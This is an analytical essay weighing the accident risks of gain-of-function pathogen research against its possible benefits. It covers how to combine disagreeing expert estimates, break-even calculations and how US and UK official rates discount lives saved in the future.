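They do for a transmissible bird influenza virus, which has a known route from one infected worker to a pandemic. But an analyst who always enters a 1 percent chance of a flaw and a 1 in 10,000 risk will get 1 in a million for everything, including work on a harmless soil microbe. The analyst has to estimate the second number for each experiment. A mistake about the ventilation system would barely change the risk from the soil microbe, because it couldn't cause a pandemic even if it escaped.

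The analyst should make the same correction for the alternatives and the benefits. Safer research might carry an unrecognised risk, and an argument that the riskier research will almost certainly prevent no deaths might be wrong. Correcting only the accident estimate would bias the comparison against the riskier research.

To reduce the guesswork, Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model's predictions about smaller, more common events, and having separate teams argue for and against safety. Fouchier's model, for example, predicts less than one infection in a million years at his facility. A single infection there would be strong evidence against the model, even if the worker infected nobody else.

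### Combining experts who disagree

In the formula, a flawed argument and a rival expert play much the same role. Giving Fouchier's figure a 50 percent chance of being right and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure the other 50 percent amounts to averaging the two:

(3 in 100 billion + 1 in 10,000) ÷ 2 = about 1 in 20,000

Another method is to average the logarithms, which gives the *geometric mean*. For two estimates, this is the square root of their product, or about 1 in 18 million here. The first answer is roughly 900 times the second. With 20 million deaths per pandemic, the expected toll is either 1,000 deaths per year or about one, depending on the method.

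The methods give different results because an ordinary average is taken over the probabilities themselves, while a logarithmic one is taken over their orders of magnitude. Fouchier's figure is so close to zero that the ordinary average is about half of the higher estimate, and making his figure a thousand times smaller would barely change it. The same change would lower the logarithmic average about 32-fold.

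Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, compared three infection rates per laboratory-year: 1 in 500 from accident reports, 1 in 5,000 as his own guess for a very careful laboratory, and Fouchier's 1 in a million. For 30 laboratories working for ten years, these rates imply a 45 percent, 5.8 percent and 0.03 percent chance of at least one infection. Fouchier objected that only a little more than a handful of laboratories did this work. The ordinary average of the three rates is about 1 in 1,400, and the geometric mean is about 1 in 14,000. Including the 1 in 5,000 estimate narrows the gap between the two averages, but they still differ by a factor of about ten.

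The ordinary average is the right choice for an expected-value calculation if the estimates are competing and one of them is roughly correct. Each estimate's weight is the chance that it is right, so the weights need not be equal. Someone who gives Fouchier's figure a 99 percent chance of being right gets an average of 1 in a million again. To get an average as low as the geometric mean, they would have to give Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being right.

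The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are measuring the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It then estimates the median of the plausible values. The expected toll, however, depends on their mean, which is higher because the large values pull it up. If the logarithm of the true risk follows a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten, the mean is about 14 times the median.

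Both methods are vulnerable to extreme claims. One expert who says the risk is 1 in 10 can dominate an ordinary average, and one who says it is zero reduces a geometric mean to zero, whatever the others think. Giving each paper equal weight doesn't solve this, since several published estimates use the same American accident reports. The weights should depend on the evidence behind each estimate. Neither method adds extra caution to account for uncertainty about the probabilities, and adding it would need a separate justification.

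Combining the disputed inputs is often more informative than combining the final answers, but the analyst has to allow for failures that occur together. Suppose two safeguards each reduce the risk 100-fold when they work, and each has a 5 percent chance of not working at all. Together they reduce the average risk about 280-fold if they fail independently, but only about 20-fold if they always fail together because the same unnoticed accident defeats both.

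## Estimating what the research will be worth

Estimates of how many people a laboratory accident might kill differ by factors of thousands, but hardly anyone has estimated how many lives gain-of-function research might save. Greene and Casagrande (2022) observed in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* that experts argue about the public health benefits mostly without numbers.

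Defenders say the research improves the surveillance of animal viruses, the choice of vaccine strains, the development of treatments and basic knowledge of how viruses work. Each of these claims depends on a chain of events, much as the accident risk does:

**expected lives saved = expected deaths from the threat × chance that the finding improves the response × share of deaths that the better response prevents**

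Suppose, using invented numbers, that a virus has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. If a finding has a 20 percent chance of leading to an earlier response, and that response would prevent 5 percent of the deaths, the finding saves 1,000 lives on average. The chance of an earlier response is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on everything that people outside the laboratory have to do, but there are some real cases to learn from.

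### Surveillance of animal viruses

Gain-of-function experiments can identify genetic markers associated with easier spread between mammals. Health agencies can then look for those markers in viruses from birds, pigs and patients. The CDC uses a scoring tool to rank animal influenza viruses and decide which to prepare for first. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, an influenza researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, defended the research at the 2014 symposium that the National Academies recorded, saying that the information in the tool came from gain-of-function studies at some point, in some cases perhaps as far back as the 1970s.

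It is less clear that they can find a dangerous virus in time. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird influenza, involving over 5 million birds. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, found that a major public database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds in that period, and that most were over eight months old when they became available. Faster sequencing would shorten the delay, but it can't help with animals that nobody samples. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, surveillance had found no close relative of the virus in pigs for 12 years. The epidemiologist Christophe Fraser, who gave that example at the symposium, added that scientists had recognised H5N1, H7N9, MERS and Ebola as threats before anyone did these experiments.

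A marker also has to have the same effect in a new strain as it did in the laboratory. When researchers put the changes from one of the disputed H5N1 studies into a more recent H5N1 strain, they did not have the same effect. Adam, Magee and colleagues, who oppose the research, accept this result in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017), and so do Imperiale, Howard and Casadevall, who support it, in *The Silver Lining in Gain-of-Function Experiments with Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2018). Colin Russell, who studies influenza evolution, warned the symposium that too much attention to known markers could cause people to overlook others. In that case, the benefit could even be negative.

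Defenders can reasonably reply that the exact mutations matter less than how they change the virus, as Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, argued in Undark's 2024 article *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. The two H5N1 studies found different mutations with similar effects, so researchers can look for the effects. Fouchier told the symposium that surveillance laboratories were already using tests from his work to look for such effects, and that people were expecting a lot from papers published only two years earlier. That was a fair point in 2014, but four years later Imperiale and colleagues still found it unclear how much surveillance had benefited.

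Finally, someone must act on the warning, and H7N9, another bird influenza, is a discouraging example. Lipsitch and Galvani noted that this virus had infected people, had probably spread between some of them and could pass through the air between ferrets. That was much stronger evidence of danger than a genetic marker, yet most of China's live bird markets stayed open. According to Undark, the virus caused nearly 1,600 confirmed human cases and about 600 deaths before infections subsided, after China began vaccinating chickens in 2017.

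Sutton proposed an experiment in 2018 to learn whether certain mutations would make H7N9 more transmissible. After a three-year review, NIH would let him use only a weakened strain, so he still doesn't know the answer. But China had started vaccinating chickens without that knowledge.

### Choosing vaccine strains

A World Health Organization network of influenza laboratories meets twice a year to choose strains for the seasonal vaccine. It also decides which animal viruses to develop a *candidate vaccine virus* for, a safe version that manufacturers can use to start production. The network can't make one for every new virus, so information about which strains are most dangerous could help it choose.

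The best-documented case comes from Cambodia, where 26 people caught H5N1 in 2013. Viruses from the patients had several markers that gain-of-function experiments had linked to infecting mammals or spreading between them, and the network decided to prepare a candidate vaccine. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues said in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014) that without those experiments there would have been no reason to design a vaccine virus from this strain.

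The same article explains, however, that the experts had already proposed a new candidate for that branch of H5N1, because human cases were rising and the older candidates no longer matched the virus well. The experiments gave the work priority over candidates for other branches and helped determine which strain the network used. Without the experiments, Cambodia's outbreak would probably still have led to a new candidate, but a later or slightly different one.

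According to Adam and colleagues, the quick response to the case may have brought a usable vaccine at least a month closer, but investigators later found that the virus had not spread between people and that the worrying changes had arisen in the patients rather than in poultry. Nobody can show that the response prevented a pandemic. Manufacturers would still have needed at least three to six months to supply a vaccine, which would have been too late to affect the peak of an epidemic that had already begun.

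In some pandemics, getting a vaccine a month sooner would matter a great deal. Philip Dormitzer, who then worked on vaccines at Novartis, cited an estimate that the 2009 vaccine would have prevented 300,000 to 430,000 more cases in the United States for each week sooner it arrived. If the effect adds up from week to week, four weeks would have prevented 1.2 to 1.7 million. But the month saved in Cambodia is worth something only if a similar strain causes a pandemic. By 2014 the network had made 26 vaccine candidates for H5N1, which had not yet caused a pandemic.

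At the symposium, people who work on vaccines disagreed about the research. Peter Hale, of the Foundation for Vaccine Research, thought its benefit for vaccines was tiny at most and a long way off. Wain-Hobson (2013), in *Pandemic influenza viruses*, had already denied that experiments to make bird influenza more transmissible would predict a pandemic or produce more effective vaccines. Dormitzer said the research wasn't essential to how companies made vaccines at the time, but might help them work faster in the long run.

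Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Schultz-Cherry and colleagues also credit gain-of-function research with decades of work on weakening lethal bird viruses and making vaccine strains grow well in eggs. These benefits are real and large. But when Inglesby asked whether yearly vaccine production relied on research with highly transmissible, highly virulent strains, Dormitzer said it did not. The published accident estimates concern research with such strains. An analyst who counts every vaccine improvement as a benefit is therefore comparing the gains from a large field with the risks of a small part of it.

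### Treatments

The evidence is better for treatments, and most of it concerns coronaviruses. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists had no convenient animal for testing drugs. Researchers eventually altered the mice and adapted the virus until the animals developed a disease like the human one. Imperiale and colleagues report that the adapted virus helped show that the antiviral remdesivir worked. Doctors later gave the drug to people with COVID-19.

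In this case at least, one can trace the path from an experiment to a medicine. But the experiment didn't produce the drug, which its developers had originally intended for Ebola. The benefit is the value of any earlier or stronger evidence the animal test gave doctors that the drug might work against coronaviruses.

Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, gave the symposium another example. Safer tests had identified one bat coronavirus that could infect human cells, but only a gain-of-function experiment identified a second as a threat. An existing SARS vaccine and an antibody treatment failed against both. Learning this before an outbreak is useful, but it saves lives only if someone then develops a vaccine or treatment that works more broadly.

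Some critics accept that this work may be worthwhile. In *Scientific American*, Lipsitch wrote that adapting MERS and SARS viruses to laboratory animals "might be different" from creating more dangerous influenza strains. But he told *Undark* that the H5N1 studies had provided no new information useful for developing countermeasures for people.

### The value of knowledge

Before 2012, nobody knew whether H5N1 had failed to spread between people because of a biological barrier or because the necessary mutations had not yet happened. The two ferret studies showed that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, argue that only an experiment could have settled this. But Lipsitch (2018), in *Why Do Exceptionally Dangerous Gain-of-Function Experiments in Influenza?*, concludes that safe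 methods had already produced findings similar to nearly every gain-of-function finding cited for its public health value.

Both can be right, because certainty doesn't always change a decision. Suppose a government would stockpile H5N1 vaccine if it saw at least a 10 percent chance that the virus could adapt to people. If the government already puts the chance at 50 percent, proof that the virus can adapt wouldn't change its decision. Proof that the virus can't adapt would save the cost of the vaccine, but a failed experiment wouldn't prove that, since the virus might adapt in a way the experiment didn't test. Imperiale, who has defended gain-of-function research for years, suggested to Undark that authorities might simply start stockpiling H5N1 vaccine as a hedge.

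Knowledge can also have uses that nobody foresees. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* gives the example of the French chemist Claude Louis Berthollet, who worked out the composition of ammonia in 1785. He could not have known that Fritz Haber would synthesise it in 1909, or that synthetic ammonia would help feed a growing world population.

Several scientists conclude from this that nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research in advance. Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist who helped plan the symposium, called it impossible. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, wrote that the value of research "cannot be measured in real time". In a 2014 paper that The New Atlantis quotes, they and the philosopher Don Howard argued that counting the value of knowledge could justify taking more risk than we otherwise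 would.

Nobody can forecast a discovery's uses a century ahead, but this doesn't show that the benefits are large enough to justify a particular risk. Unforeseen uses can also be harmful. Haber's process for making ammonia is used to produce fertiliser, but Germany also used it to make munitions in the First World War.

Funders also rank projects with uncertain results every day, and Imperiale and Casadevall make such judgements themselves. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, they propose that the importance of the scientific question should determine how much risk is acceptable. They would consider an experiment testing whether a wild virus could spread between mammals, but not one that gave HIV a new way to spread. In *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), they added that researchers should have strong evidence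 that the change to the virus could happen naturally.

Greene and Casagrande turned this kind of ranking into six yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer before the research begins, without predicting its results. The answers depend mainly on whether the pathogen is circulating in people or domestic animals, and whether the specific variants under study exist in nature or are likely to evolve. Research on a virus now infecting people ranks near the top of a five-level scale, while research on a variant that would probably never arise naturally ranks near the bottom, unless the research could help develop a countermeasure.

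The ranking applies only to the maximum benefit, which equals the expected harm from the disease, because research can't prevent more harm than the disease would cause. A project could rank highly and still achieve nothing, so the analyst also has to estimate how much of that maximum it is likely to deliver.

### A break-even test

Instead of forecasting the benefit, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to outweigh the accident risk:

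**required cut in natural pandemic deaths = expected accident deaths ÷ (expected natural deaths a year × years the benefit lasts)**

Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 500,000 people a year, and a benefit from the research lasts ten years. The research could then help prevent some of the 5 million deaths expected over that decade. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply 2,000 to 1.6 million expected accident deaths per laboratory-year. To offset those deaths, one laboratory-year of research would have to cut natural pandemic deaths over the decade by 0.04 to 32 percent.

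The figure of 500,000 is only an illustration. Adam and colleagues cite an estimate that the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed 46 million people, which averages 460,000 a year over a century. Using that average gives almost the same answer. The table also shows two other ways to count natural deaths.

| Expected natural pandemic deaths a year | Required cut if accidents cause 2,000 expected deaths | Required cut if they cause 1.6 million |
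|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (illustration) | 0.04% | 32% |
| 460,000 (three influenza pandemics) | 0.043% | 35% |
| 730,000 (the same, plus COVID-19) | 0.027% | 22% |
| 1.6 million (influenza since 1889, adjusted to the 2020 population) | 0.013% | 10% |

The third row uses the 27 million COVID-19 deaths that The New Atlantis reports, and assumes that the pandemic began naturally. If it began in a laboratory, those deaths are evidence about the accident risk instead. The row also favors influenza research, which might do little against a coronavirus.

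The last row uses Cirillo and Taleb's population-adjusted death tolls, which total about 206 million in some 130 years, or 1.6 million a year. Adjusting for population growth makes the comparison with today's accident risk fairer, but this rate may be too high because it doesn't allow for modern medicine.

In every row, the required cut ranges from tiny to very large. A benefit of 0.04 percent is impossible to rule out, but nobody has offered evidence that a year's work in one laboratory could prevent a third of all pandemic deaths. Anyone who accepts the higher accident estimates can therefore reject the research without forecasting its benefits precisely, though the details of the benefits matter at the lower estimates.

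They matter even at accident estimates well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Fouchier's estimate, after the correction for possible error, implies about 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The hypothetical finding that saves 1,000 lives would easily justify one year of work at that risk. It would not justify a year of work at 2,000 expected deaths, or 60 laboratory-years at 20 expected deaths each, which total about 1,200.

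That last case shows why the accident deaths and the benefit have to cover the same amount of work. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have 100 times the expected accident deaths of one laboratory-year, or 200,000 to 160 million on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. With 460,000 natural pandemic deaths a year and ten years of benefit, the programme would need to prevent 4.3 percent of those deaths to offset the low estimate. To offset the high estimate, it would need to prevent about 35 times as many deaths as natural pandemics cause, which is impossible.

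The comparison should also count only the natural deaths that the research could prevent. Suppose a tenth of expected pandemic deaths would come from viruses like H5N1. One laboratory-year of research that helps only against those viruses would have to cut those deaths by 0.43 percent at the low end and about 350 percent at the high end. At the high end, the research would not outweigh its accident risk even if it eliminated the disease.

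How long the benefit lasts depends on when other scientists would have learned the same thing. If safer research would produce the same knowledge in two years, the analyst should count only two years of benefit, and the required cut becomes five times as large. If the same money could fund other useful work, only the cut beyond what that work would achieve counts. The formula treats a death prevented in ten years as equal to an accident death today, so any discount for delay would raise the required cut further.

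### When laboratory results don't carry over to people

Both sides of the debate accept that ferrets are an imperfect guide to how influenza spreads between people. An analyst who cites this doubt to lower the estimated accident risk must also lower the estimated benefit, because the same doubt makes the experiment less useful as a warning.

Doubt about whether ferret results apply to people can't change whether the research passes an expected-value test if it reduces the expected benefits and harms by the same proportion. Suppose an experiment would save 5,000 lives and cause 2,000 deaths on average if ferrets were a perfect guide. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the result holds for people, and otherwise it has no effect, the experiment saves 500 lives and causes 200 deaths on average. The expected net gain falls from 3,000 lives to 300 but remains positive.

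However, the research improves surveillance only if the markers found in the laboratory virus also help identify dangerous strains in nature. The modified virus could be dangerous to people even if they don't. Undark reports Lipsitch's objection that mutations that appear in the laboratory may not be the ones that arise in the wild, where viruses face different pressures. If the markers have only a 20 percent chance of being useful for other strains, the experiment's expected benefit falls from 500 lives to 100 while the expected deaths stay at 200, so the research does more harm than good.

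Sutton's argument that different mutations can have similar effects would raise that 20 percent. With these invented numbers, the research breaks even at 40 percent.

The MERS work in mice can look better if the virus's adaptation to mice doesn't carry over to people. A drug test needs the disease in mice to resemble the disease in people, but it doesn't need the adapted virus to spread between people. Baric told the symposium that adapting a coronavirus to spread between ferrets would probably make it worse at attaching to human cells. If adapting one to mice has the same effect, the risk could fall without reducing the benefit.

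## Discounting benefits that arrive later

A laboratory accident could start a pandemic this year, while the lives that the research saves may be decades away. Governments usually count later costs and benefits for less than immediate ones, so there is an argument for shrinking the research's benefits before comparing them with the accident risk. The *discount rate* is the percentage by which the value shrinks each year. If r is the rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives:

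**present value = benefit ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ**

Suppose a year of work in one laboratory will save 1,000 lives in 20 years. Those lives count as 673 lives today at an annual discount rate of 2 percent, 554 at 3 percent and 258 at 7 percent. If the same year of work causes 400 expected accident deaths, the research passes an expected-value test at 3 percent and fails at 7 percent.

Over 20 years, using a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 7 percent makes the benefit 2.6 times as large. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the accident toll, where the highest figure is hundreds of times the lowest. Over longer periods, the choice of rate can determine the conclusion. Broughel (2020) calculates in *The Social Discount Rate* that 10,000 lives saved a century from now count as 520 at 3 percent and only 12 at 7 percent.

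Some of the accident risk also lies in the future. A modified virus can stay in a freezer for decades, as the 1977 influenza virus probably did, and someone may mishandle it long after the experiment ends. An analyst who discounts later benefits should discount these accidents at the same rate.

### Four reasons for discounting

People who want to discount the benefits may have any of four reasons in mind, and they often run them together.

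One is impatience, which economists call *pure time preference*. Most people would rather have something good now than later, even if they are certain to get it. Impatience is the only one of the four that treats a later benefit as less important just because it is later.

Another reason to discount later benefits is that people will probably be richer in the future. An extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so it makes sense to discount money that goes to people in a wealthier society. This is a poor reason to discount lives, though, because a rich person doesn't lose less by dying.

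The benefit may also never arrive. The vaccine might not work, the virus might disappear, a better technology might make the finding obsolete, or a catastrophe might leave nobody to use it. This reason for discounting applies to lives as much as to money.

Finally, somebody else might make the discovery anyway. For both lives and money, that limits how long the research makes a difference, but it doesn't make each year of benefit less valuable.

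### The Ramsey formula

Many governments base their discount rates on a rule that Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and economist, published in 1928:

**r = δ + μg**

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The term μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption makes an extra pound worth about 1 percent less.

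The UK added a third term, L, for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British finance ministry, list the values behind the rate that the UK used until this year:

0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

This formula has terms for impatience, wealth and the chance of losing the benefit. It doesn't need a term for the chance that others would make the discovery, because the analyst can account for that when estimating the benefit.

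For health, the UK left out the wealth term, μg, which lowered the rate from 3.5 to 1.5 percent. At 1.5 percent, 1,000 lives saved 20 years from now count as much as 742 saved today, compared with 503 at 3.5 percent.

Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money and then discount it like everything else. This gives almost the same answer if the analyst assumes that the money value of a life rises as people get richer. If it rises by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3.5 percent, the 1,000 lives count as 747. An analyst who mistakenly holds the value of a life constant while discounting at the full rate gets 503 again, which is about a third too low.

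The legal scholars Arden Rowell and Cass Sunstein argue that analysts who put a money value on lives are discounting only the money. Broughel replies that money is only a unit for comparing different things. He is right that converting lives to money can't justify the discount by itself, because someone still has to decide how much a life saved in 20 years is worth compared with one saved today.

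### A discovery brought forward

Suppose a laboratory makes a discovery this year that will save 100 lives a year on average, starting in ten years. An analyst who assumes the benefit lasts forever and discounts it at 3 percent a year gets a total of about 2,555 lives.

Now suppose that another laboratory would have made the same discovery five years later and taken the same ten years to put it to use. From year 15 onward, the world is no better off than it would have been without the first laboratory's work. The research therefore adds only five years of benefit, which is 500 lives saved, or 351 after discounting. Counting the benefit as permanent overstates its value about sevenfold.

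Without discounting, the permanent stream would be worth an infinite number of lives, while the five years would still be worth 500. So an analyst who asks what would have happened otherwise doesn't need a high discount rate to keep the total reasonable.

Nobody knows when a rival would succeed. If the chance is 20 percent each year, the average lead is five years, and the expected benefit is again 500 lives. The chance that the lead has survived falls by a fifth each year, much as it would under a steep discount rate, which may be why people include the chance of a rival succeeding in the rate. But this decline should start in year ten, when the benefits begin, because a rival would also need ten years to turn the discovery into something useful. Starting it today would cut the estimated benefit by almost 90 percent.

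The same reasoning applies to the accident risk. If the other laboratory would have run an equally dangerous experiment in five years, and now won't, the first laboratory has made the risk come sooner without adding to it. If the other laboratory repeats the experiment anyway, or would have used a safer method, the whole risk is extra.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Matt Clancy, an economist who works on science funding, gave the example of a reform that speeds up science as a whole by 10 percent, which would put it about a year ahead after ten years. Dangerous discoveries would also arrive about a year earlier. A head start has permanent value only if it prevents something irreversible, such as deaths or a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

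### Counting the same doubt twice

If a finding has a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise leads to nothing, its expected benefit is 500 lives saved. An analyst who then discounts the 500 at 3.5 percent a year for 20 years because research is uncertain counts the same uncertainty twice and gets about 250.

Analysts can easily count the risk of failure twice by accident, because official discount rates may already include an allowance for it. Freeman and Groom point out that L, a 1 percent component of the UK's annual rate, covered the end of civilisation, individual deaths and obsolescence, in unspecified proportions. That 1 percent reduces the value of a benefit arriving in 20 years by 18 percent. They recommend accounting for obsolescence in the estimate of the benefit rather than in the discount rate.

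Another reason to keep the risk of failure out of the discount rate is that the rate treats risk as building up steadily with time, and many research failures don't work like that. If a vaccine has a 50 percent chance of working, that chance may be the same whether it takes five years to develop or 20, but a rate of 3.5 percent would remove 16 percent of the benefit in the first case and half in the second.

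The discount rate can reasonably include the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, because that chance builds up over time. If it were 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure), it would reduce the expected benefit by 2 percent over 20 years and 63 percent over 1,000 years.

### The case against discounting lives

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one death today counts for as much as a billion deaths about 700 years from now. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject discounting deaths this way. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1992 that the moral importance of a death doesn't shrink with time. They thought analysts should consider each of the usual reasons for discounting separately, because none justifies a fixed yearly reduction in how much people matter.

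The philosopher John Broome distinguishes discounting goods from discounting well-being. It can be right to discount future goods, because resources invested today usually produce more goods later, but that doesn't make it right to discount the well-being of the people who will use them.

Defenders of discounting often argue that money invested today may save more people later. At 3 percent a year, $1 million grows to $1.8 million in 20 years. But lives can't earn interest, and in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes, one of the consultancy's directors, notes that people can't save health either. He adds that many would happily accept slightly worse health today in exchange for better health later. Broughel cites Cowen and Parfit's objection that the investment argument is circular, because the return on investment depends partly on savers' impatience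 and so can't also justify it.

A cleverer defence of discounting lives is that a funder who discounts only money would delay forever. If its money earns 3 percent a year and the cost of saving a life never changes, waiting another year always lets it save 3 percent more people, so it never spends anything. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes this problem. The problem is a difficulty for health budgets, though in practice the best opportunities don't last. It matters less for gain-of-function research, where the main comparison is between deaths from accidents and deaths prevented, neither of which can be invested like money.

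Others object that if future people count fully, and there are enough of them, the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything for them. That would be too much to ask, but a limit on how much people must sacrifice would solve the problem directly, without treating later deaths as less bad.

Another argument for discounting, a democratic one, is that a government should respect its citizens' preferences, and its citizens are impatient. Broughel answers that people are impatient only during their own lives: "No one is impatiently waiting to be born." Even within one lifetime, a person's wish for an earlier holiday is little guide to how to weigh a stranger's death in 2046 against another stranger's death today.

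The case against discounting for impatience seems stronger. CETEx, a research centre that made a submission to the UK review, recommended setting δ, the rate of this discounting, to zero on similar grounds. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5 percent, citing available evidence and expert opinion, but advised officials to publish the undiscounted effects of very long projects so that people can debate fairness separately.

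For most pathogen research, the choice between those two values hardly matters. At a discount rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 lives saved 20 years from now count as 905. The choice becomes important only when the analysis includes people who will live centuries from now.

### A low rate can make the research look worse

A low discount rate gives more weight to the research's distant benefits, which its supporters might welcome, but it adds much more weight to the harm of a catastrophe that removes future generations.

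The last column of the table uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from this kind of research would end civilisation for good. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 million births a year for the next 10,000 years, or a trillion in all.

| Discount rate | 1,000 lives saved in 20 years | A trillion future people | Expected loss of future people per pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
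| 0% | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 980 | 100 billion | 10 million |
| 1% | 820 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 3% | 554 | 3.3 billion | 330,000 |
| 7% | 258 | 1.4 billion | 140,000 |

Lowering the discount rate from 3 percent to zero nearly doubles the research benefit but multiplies the loss of future people by 300. In the earlier invented example, a laboratory pandemic killed 47 million people on average. Counting future generations raises that loss by less than 1 percent at a 3 percent rate and triples it at zero.

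The research might also make a collapse less likely, by helping people survive a natural pandemic or a deliberate attack. A low discount rate increases the weight of that benefit as much as it increases the weight of an accident that causes a collapse. If future generations count fully, the result depends mostly on whether the research raises or lowers the chance of collapse, and there is very little evidence about either effect.

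### Official rates in the US and UK

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis. For regulations, its Circular A-4 requires agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. The same rates apply to health and money.

This is the 2003 version of the circular. A 2023 version had lowered the discount rate to 2 percent. One of the nine outside reviewers recalls in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of them thought the discounting changes were ill-advised. Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025) explain in *Stress discounting* that an executive order of January 2025 led to the return of the 2003 version, which also allows a lower rate for effects on future generations.

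In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 guidance for federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 version, which has a standard discount rate of 7 percent (Vought, 2025). OMB publishes another set of rates every year, but agencies may not use them for cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment (OMB, 2026).

British departments follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), and the Treasury revised its approach to discounting in October 2026. The standard discount rate fell from 3.5 to 3 percent, and the government promised to reassess it every five years, according to the University of York (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

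Freeman and Groom recommended ending the separate 1.5 percent discount rate for health. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which medicines to pay for, never adopted that rate as its standard. It decided to keep its own rate of 3.5 percent after reviewing its methods in 2022, according to a health department answer published by Parallel Parliament.

| Rate | Use | 1,000 lives saved in 20 years |
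|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | UK health, before the 2026 revision | 742 |
| 3% | UK standard since 2026; lower US rate for regulations | 554 |
| 3.5% | UK standard before 2026; NICE after its 2022 review | 503 |
| 7% | Higher US rate for regulations; US spending programmes | 258 |

An American agency could therefore report that the same research saves 554 lives or 258. For an expected value, it is better to average these results than to average the two rates, which gives 5 percent. Broughel describes this method for someone who thinks each rate has a 50 percent chance of being right. The average is 406 lives, equivalent to a single rate of about 4.6 percent. Over a century, the equivalent rate falls to about 3.7 percent, because the benefit nearly vanishes at 7 percent and almost all of the average comes from the lower rate.

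This is one reason for using a rate that falls over time. Freeman and Groom found another reason in British data going back to 1830, which don't rule out long periods of slower growth. They recommended a rate of 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent up to year 75 and 2.25 percent after that.

### Rates that depend on the project's risk

A railway is most useful when the economy is booming and many people want to travel, while a hospital or a stockpile of medical supplies is most useful during a health crisis, when people are poorer and need help more. Christian Gollier argues in *The social cost of ignoring risk* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2024) that governments should therefore discount the hospital's benefits at a lower rate than the railway's.

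Few governments adjust the discount rate for the risk of each project. Norway sorted projects into risk classes but stopped in 2012 because the choice of class seemed arbitrary. France asks officials to estimate how closely each project's benefits follow the economy, but very few try, and most use a default value that gives a discount rate of 3.2 percent.

Cherbonnier and colleagues propose a simpler method called stress discounting. The analyst estimates a project's benefits in two scenarios, one normal and one catastrophic, and uses the Ramsey formula to find a separate discount rate for each. The project's value is the average of the two present values, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

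For example, with Freeman and Groom's values of 0.5 percent for δ and 1.25 for μ, the discount rate is about 2.4 percent if consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year in normal times. If consumption shrinks by 2 percent a year in the catastrophe, the rate is −2 percent, because people will be poorer than they are today and an extra pound will help them more. At these rates, a benefit of £1 million in 20 years is worth about £625,000 today if it arrives in normal times and £1.5 million if it arrives in the catastrophe.

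Freeman and Groom recommended a rough version of this adjustment, a discount rate of 1.5 percent for projects that protect society against severe shocks. They gave pandemic preparedness as an example, so a defender of gain-of-function research might argue for discounting its benefits at this lower rate.

The claim is reasonable for economic benefits but much weaker for lives, because the adjustment depends on the wealth term in the Ramsey formula, which matters for money. If the money value of a life rises and falls with people's incomes, 1,000 lives saved in 20 years count as about 840 in normal times and 1,000 in the catastrophe. The catastrophe therefore raises the value of saving lives by only about a fifth, while it makes a benefit in money 2.4 times as valuable.

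The economic damage from a laboratory pandemic would also come when people were poorer. If the pandemic cut consumption by 10 percent within a year, each further pound lost would count as about £1.14, using the same value of μ. An analyst who gives the research extra credit for helping during a pandemic should apply this extra weight to the cost of causing one.

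## Weighing faster science against engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy, the economist who gave the example of speeding up science by 10 percent, has built a model that measures the benefits of research and the risk of a biological catastrophe in the same unit. The model covers science as a whole, and the catastrophes it considers come mainly from deliberate misuse of biotechnology, not from accidents in one field. It therefore can't settle whether gain-of-function research is worth the risk, but it shows how to compare small gains for billions of people with a remote chance of disaster.

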